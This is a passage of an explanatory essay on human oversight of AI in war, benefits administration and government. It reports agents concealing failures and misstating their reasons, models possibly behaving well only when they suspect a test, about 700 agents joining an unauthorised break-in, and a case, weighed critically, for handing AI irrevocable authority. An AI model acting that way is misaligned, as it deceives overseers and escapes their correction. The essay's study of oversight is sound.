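The number of names would not have made such speed necessary either. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could complete in 23 days. Some targets might have moved in that time, but whoever set the pace would have been choosing between speed and care, a choice a missile crew doesn't have.

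The two accounts conflict about what Lavender was, but less directly about the checks. The army describes what its directives require, while the sources describe what they say happened. Both descriptions of the checks could be true, as with the British employers whose managers were supposed to review every job applicant but only glanced at some. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from Britain's Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), argues that the evidence suggests more concern for speed than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what evidence they opened would help establish what happened.

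### Human judgment before the battle

In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues that last-minute approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Santoro gives the example of soldiers who receive a report linking a threat to a white van and then see one, which may contain attackers or a family. They can miss a real threat or kill innocent people, and any policy that reduces one risk increases the other.

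Santoro wants commanders to settle this trade-off in advance instead of leaving it to tired and frightened soldiers. They could do this with the threshold rule for benefit claims. If attacking innocent people is nine times as bad as missing a real threat, soldiers should fire only when the probability of a threat is above 90 per cent. But the threshold should differ between a van beside a school and a van on an empty road. Commanders would have to specify how the harms vary with the setting, and the system would have to recognise the school.

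In Santoro's scheme, operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unexpected pattern of attacks, and do not second-guess individual decisions. This fits the Patriot case, where crews failed to prevent individual mistakes but stopped the system from repeating them.

Santoro also answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for rules, asking why one person under pressure should do better in a situation too new for a model with extensive data to handle. This reply is convincing if the person knows only what the system knows, which is the case Santoro has in mind. It does not cover the F-15E crew, who could see a church that the planners did not know about.

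American policy is compatible with either view. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Santoro, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. In a monograph on the policy, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define this judgment across the whole process of an attack and not fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

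Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to go further and set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. It argues that autonomy is most useful when fighting is fast or communications fail, but that AI models are also most fragile and automation bias strongest in those conditions. This is a good reason not to rely on the machine alone, but also a reason to doubt a bare requirement for approval, because a biased operator may approve everything. A useful legal minimum would have to require that the operator is present and has enough time and evidence to judge the decision.

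### Approving every action of an AI agent

AI agents create a similar problem in offices. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing records and sending messages, and can ask its user to approve each step.

Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each. Reviewing them all would take five people per agent. With only one reviewer, the agent would run at a fifth of its speed. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, that reviewer would see a harmful one about every eight hours, and few people could stay alert for something so rare.

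In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the usual result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They give several reasons why supervising an agent is hard. Users are trying to do their own work at the same time. To judge one step properly, they need to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, but the agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. The agent's account of its work may also mislead them, because agents sometimes conceal failures or give reasons that did not drive their actions.

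People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

Careless approval might also make later agents harder to supervise. If developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, a model may learn to produce confident summaries that people accept quickly. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as possible but do not show that it has happened. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and they acknowledge that users may dislike tools that slow them down.

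Even a perfectly attentive reviewer could miss a problem that is visible only across many steps. Suppose the claims agency uses an AI agent to recalculate 1,000 payments after a change in the law. Each edit may look plausible by itself, and the reviewer would need a list of all the edits to see that everyone with irregular earnings had lost money.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that save the reviewer's attention for the decisions that need it:

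- The agent acts freely within limits that people have set.
- Software checks anything that does not require judgment.
- The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- The agent cannot take a step with serious consequences until a person has explicitly verified it.

Such a workflow greatly reduces the number of reviews. If ten agents take 6,000 actions an hour and one in 100 has serious consequences, people need to review 60 actions an hour. One person could judge them all at a minute each, or five people at five minutes each. Spending 30 seconds on every action would take 50 people. The reduction depends on sorting the actions correctly, because the other 5,940 go ahead without individual approval.

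### Leading in advance

A person can lead this kind of work by fixing the goal, the limits, the conditions for stopping and the irreversible steps that need consent. For the 1,000 recalculated payments, a manager at the claims agency might write:

| What the manager fixes | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Work out what each claimant is owed under the new law |
| Limits | Read the agency's files and draft changes in batches of 50; do not alter bank details or contact employers |
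| Conditions for stopping | Stop if earnings records are missing, or if more than ten payments in a batch would fall |
| Steps that need consent | Do not cut a payment, demand money or delete a record until an examiner has judged the case |

If 60 payments would fall, examiners can spend 45 minutes on each of those cases in 45 hours, whereas doing the same for all 1,000 would take 750 hours. The batches also limit the harm from a fault the instructions didn't anticipate. If someone reviews each batch before the next one starts, even a fault that affects every claim can reach only 50 before a person sees the results.

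The manager leads the policy, and the examiners lead the 60 decisions to cut a payment. Nobody leads the other 940 decisions, so the agency would need a law that lets software make them.

Armies use similar methods. War on the Rocks describes CODE, an American programme in which one person supervises a group of drones with commands such as "orbit here" or "follow this route". Commanders also have to decide what a drone may do if it loses contact with them, and Scharre distinguishes three settings. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already authorised, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone may choose new targets. A commander who picks "fail-deadly", even after careful thought, has given up control over whom or what the drone attacks.

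Good instructions are therefore not enough for human control of a weapon. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists three requirements, one of which is proper design, testing and training. Operators must also make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful.

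### The unforeseen case

The main objection to leading in advance is that nobody can write a rule for a case they have not imagined. Stanford University's *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports an example Scharre gave. As a soldier, he encountered a little girl whom his team did not shoot, though he thinks the rules of war would have allowed it. He believes a robot programmed to follow those rules would have fired, and asks how anyone could write down in advance the difference between what is legal and what is right.

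A programmer could add a rule about children, but only after thinking of a case like this one. A broader rule that a machine may never fire at a person without human consent would have protected the girl even if nobody had foreseen her case, because someone would have had to look at her first. Limits based on an action's consequences, such as death, a lost income or a deleted record, can therefore cover many situations that the people who wrote them never imagined.

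Such limits fail if the system does not recognise the consequence. An agent may delete a file that it mistakenly treats as backed up, or send an email that seems routine but reveals a patient's illness. Humans had already authorised the F-15E crew's mission, but the facts behind it were wrong. A bomb that followed the coordinates would have hit the church. Where facts can change after people approve an action, someone also needs to be able to see the change and cancel the action.

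Requiring a person's consent can allow for judgment that no rule anticipated, though it doesn't guarantee that the person will judge well. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Scharre says that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. One success doesn't show how often officers get such decisions right. But when a false alarm could start a nuclear war, even a small chance that a person will recognize it as false is very valuable.

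Stopping to ask a person is not always safe. A ship that holds its fire during a missile attack may sink, and an AI agent handling benefits that stops on a Friday may leave people without money over the weekend. Whoever writes the conditions for stopping also has to decide what happens during the pause. The benefits agency could keep paying last month's amounts until an examiner returns, because an overpayment is easier to correct than a missed rent payment. A ship under attack may have to let its defences keep firing at missiles while a person watches for faults.

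Failures are hardest to foresee when two automated systems react to each other. Automated trading worsened the "flash crash" in American share prices in May 2010, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can stop both sides. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says there are no good answers yet to how people would control escalation, or end a war, at superhuman speeds. A commander can limit their own weapons but not the enemy's, so preventing this kind of failure probably requires an agreement between states.

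Governments have only begun to work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, 128 states agreed to start drafting one over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The agreement leaves open whether the new rules will be binding.

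## Whether to hand authority to an AI that judges better than people

People who lead an AI agent in advance decide what it may do alone and where it must stop. This works only if they know where the limits should be, and a future AI might judge that better than they do. In chess, as engines improved, their human partners eventually had almost nothing to add. Some people who build AI expect much the same in medicine, science and government.

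The argument for handing authority to an AI starts from the principle that whoever judges best should decide. By that principle, if an AI came to judge better than people across a whole field, including which goals to pursue and which mistakes are worst, it should have authority over that field. Anyone who kept a veto would mostly use it to replace better decisions with worse ones, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode a risk score.

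Supporters of handing authority to AI point to self-driving cars, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, it could become unethical to withhold control from an AI that prevents disasters better than any person.

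But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and a regulator can take a faulty model off the road. The example supports giving an AI a task, which is much less than handing it authority.

### A task and an authority

A person who gives an AI a task sets the task's limits and can end it. An AI with full authority would set its own limits, and people could not take that authority back. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a narrow task that people cannot call off or a broad power that they can easily withdraw.

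| What people hand over | Scope | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Software settles straightforward benefit claims | Task | Yes, the agency can suspend it |
| A drone that has lost contact chooses its own targets | Task | Not while it is out of contact |
| An AI writes the benefit rules, and parliament can repeal them | Governing | Yes |
| An AI writes the rules and controls how they can be changed | Governing | No |

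People may also become unable in practice to withdraw a power that they can still withdraw in law. Suppose the claims agency lets software decide all of its 1,000 claims a month for ten years, and its examiners retire or find other work. Managers could still switch the software off, but deciding the claims by hand would take 750 hours a month, and the agency would have nobody trained to do it. It would probably keep using the software even after losing confidence in it.

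The same could happen to a whole country. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, citizens would have less power to demand their authority back.

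The agency can guard against this by keeping some examiners in practice and switching the software off for a week each year to see whether they can manage without it. A country could do the same for one service at a time, but it could hardly do so for its whole economy.

### Better judgment about values

The claims agency can check a factual judgment by finding out whether a claimant was entitled to payment. But its threshold for refusing claims also depends on how much worse it is to wrongly refuse a claim than to wrongly pay one. Two citizens who agree on every fact may disagree about that, so one would refuse a claimant whom the other would pay, and later events won't show which of them was right.

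The agency could test an AI on a related task by asking it to predict what a jury of citizens would decide after a week of hearing evidence, then convening the jury and comparing. An AI that predicted 50 juries correctly would know a good deal about what people value on reflection, but its record would not show that the juries were right. The record would also be poor evidence for trusting the AI over a jury that disagreed with it, and the AI's authority would change the result only when they disagreed.

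A supporter could reply that moral judgment can be partially tested, for example by its consistency, knowledge of the consequences and freedom from self-interest. An AI might do better than most officials on all of these, and many moral disagreements rest partly on factual mistakes that it could correct. That is a good reason to consult the AI, which a person can do while still leading the decision.

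The principle that whoever judges best should decide is also doubtful in government and medicine. Economists don't get extra votes on the budget, and a surgeon who knows better than the patient still needs the patient's consent. Democracies do give power to judges and central bankers because of their expertise, but legislatures can change those powers and appoint other people.

### Whether people can verify an AI's aims

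Even if people agreed on exactly what they wanted, they would still need to know that the AI was pursuing it. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

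This is a serious problem for the argument that people should hand over authority. An AI that judged better than people across a whole field would be much more capable than the models METR considered, so the main reason for thinking those models safe would no longer apply when people were deciding whether to put the AI in charge.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

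Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows why it is hard to be confident about an AI's aims. The company concludes that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These claims rest on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the current models, and its tests of them.

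Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model has bad aims, and each of four pieces of evidence is three times as likely to appear if its aims are good. If the four are independent, the chance of bad aims falls to 1 in 82. If all four reflect the same fact, that models behave well when they suspect a test, the chance falls only to 1 in 4. Anthropic says one of the report's limitations is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

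The difficulty extends beyond one company. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. For example, it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to do well on alignment tests. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

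People can't verify a judge's aims either, and some countries still appoint judges for life. But a court has many judges with different faults, and people have learned over centuries how judges go wrong. If copies of one AI decided every case, a flaw in its aims could affect all the cases at once.

### What it costs to stay in command

If an AI judges better than people, keeping people in command can lead to deaths that the AI would have prevented. Suppose a national health service lets AI diagnose and treat patients within limits that people can change, and this saves 900 lives a year compared with leaving doctors in charge. Giving the AI permanent authority would save 1,000, because nobody could delay or overrule it. The service can save 900 of those lives while keeping the power to withdraw the AI's authority, so giving up that power would save the other 100.

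Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has bad aims and would cause 100,000 deaths if nobody could stop it. Suppose also that people would stop it in time if they had kept the power to do so. Giving the AI permanent authority then adds 1,000 expected deaths, which equals the number of lives it would save in ten years. Over 30 years, it would save 2,000 more lives than it was expected to take. If the chance of bad aims were 5 per cent, it would take 50 years for the lives saved to equal the expected deaths.

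On some assumptions, then, people should hand authority to the AI. But whether they should depends on the probability that its aims are bad, which nobody can yet estimate well. If people wait, they can also still hand over authority later. If five more years of research would reveal whether the AI's aims were good, waiting would lose 500 lives but avoid an expected loss of 1,000.

Another drawback of human command is that some rulers abuse it. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* points out that people can lose power to machines, but also to a few other people, as in an authoritarian regime. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse orders. If AI systems obeyed whoever was in charge, a dictator would no longer need those people. Someone facing that prospect might reasonably prefer to be ruled by a benevolent AI.

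However, that choice may never be available. A dictator has no reason to give power to a benevolent AI, and whoever controlled its training at the time of the handover could choose its values. A fair handover would need institutions strong enough to keep any one group from choosing those values, and institutions that strong could also restrain human rulers.

Some people in the industry support handing over mainly because they see no way to avoid it. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone who builds AI at a large company describes permanent rule by an AI as "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the only alternative proposed so far that is neither worse nor unstable is not to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Mowshowitz is right, the health service in the example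 could not keep its power to withdraw for long once such an AI existed. That would make it urgent to decide whether to build one, but it would not show that AI rule was good.

### The dispute of November 2026

This disagreement became a public quarrel in autumn 2026. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would replace people as the driving force in society. He said it existed "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

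On 25 November Axios published Mills's report about Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Outsiders can't check how many employees think so, because the sources are anonymous. Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

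- Where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though society will need time to adapt.
- Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.
- AI systems may one day lead research groups and give orders to people.
- In one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps on the basis of human values.

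Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He wrote that such automation would save many lives but that some of it might have to slow or stop, especially using AI to build more powerful AI.

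Most of the remarks that Axios listed fit this distinction. Turning over a safety-critical decision to AI or putting it in charge of a research group can mean giving it a task. The remark about the economy is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered it as one possibility, and Mills also reports that Amodei thinks people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

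The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address the earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements are evidence against it. Williams also cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay, so the figure is best treated as an impression.

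Amodei's rivals had been calling for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman also called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric.

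Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. All of these companies, including Anthropic, sell products that automate more and more work, so the criticism has some merit but also applies to Anthropic. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal that AI companies agree to limit how intelligent superintelligent systems become and require safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

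On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends.

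Burnham's principle rules out permanent authority for an AI, but it doesn't require a person to lead or approve each decision. A benefits agency run entirely by software could satisfy the first aim if someone could notice faults and stop it. That aim is also hard to meet for the most capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

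### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to make faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Under the new version, a model should serve what people value, within boundaries set by OpenAI. It should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value, and use its own judgment when those instructions don't cover a situation.

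This is closest to human-as-lead, with most of the leading done in advance. A person sets the goal and can redirect the work, but need not judge each case. The word "ordinarily" leaves the model some room to conclude that an instruction does not express what the person really wants, which is useful when a manager makes a mistake in the instructions for 1,000 payments but risky when the model has misunderstood the manager.

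Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct leaves less room for this. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If an agent could pay claimants on time only by using a colleague's password, it would have to leave them unpaid and report the problem.

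The draft therefore protects the person's power to redirect, which is one of the tests of human-as-lead. It can't make the person use that power well, and someone who approves whatever the model proposes would still comply with the draft. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it had not yet used it in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives human oversight priority over the model's own ethical judgment during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic's reason is that people cannot yet verify an AI's motives well enough to rely on them. The company expects to give its models more autonomy as trust grows, but treats giving them irrevocable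 power as a much larger step that calls for great caution.

On its own, the constitution implies monitoring by people who can intervene. Anthropic's usage policy is stricter about high-risk uses that directly affect the public, in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and employment. It requires a qualified professional to review the output before anyone acts on it or passes it on, and it requires the organisation to disclose that it used AI. This is human-in-the-loop approval, and it has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. For example, a cursory review may be enough to comply, since a doctor who signs an AI's treatment plan after ten seconds has arguably reviewed it.

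None of the three companies asks for a centaur team. If an examiner at the claims agency insisted on refusing a claimant whom the model judged entitled to payment, the model could object, but none of the companies' rules would allow it to pay the claimant secretly. The companies accept that a model will sometimes have to give way when it is right. This does little harm when the model's judgment is only slightly better than the examiner's, and more as the gap grows.

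A developer's rules also describe only how it wants its AI to behave. METR found that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised this.

Even a model that followed its rules perfectly could be dangerous if a tyrant controlled it. In its constitution, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Refusing gives the model a small share of authority over what happens, but it can only withhold its own work. People can still shut it down, retrain it or do the work themselves.
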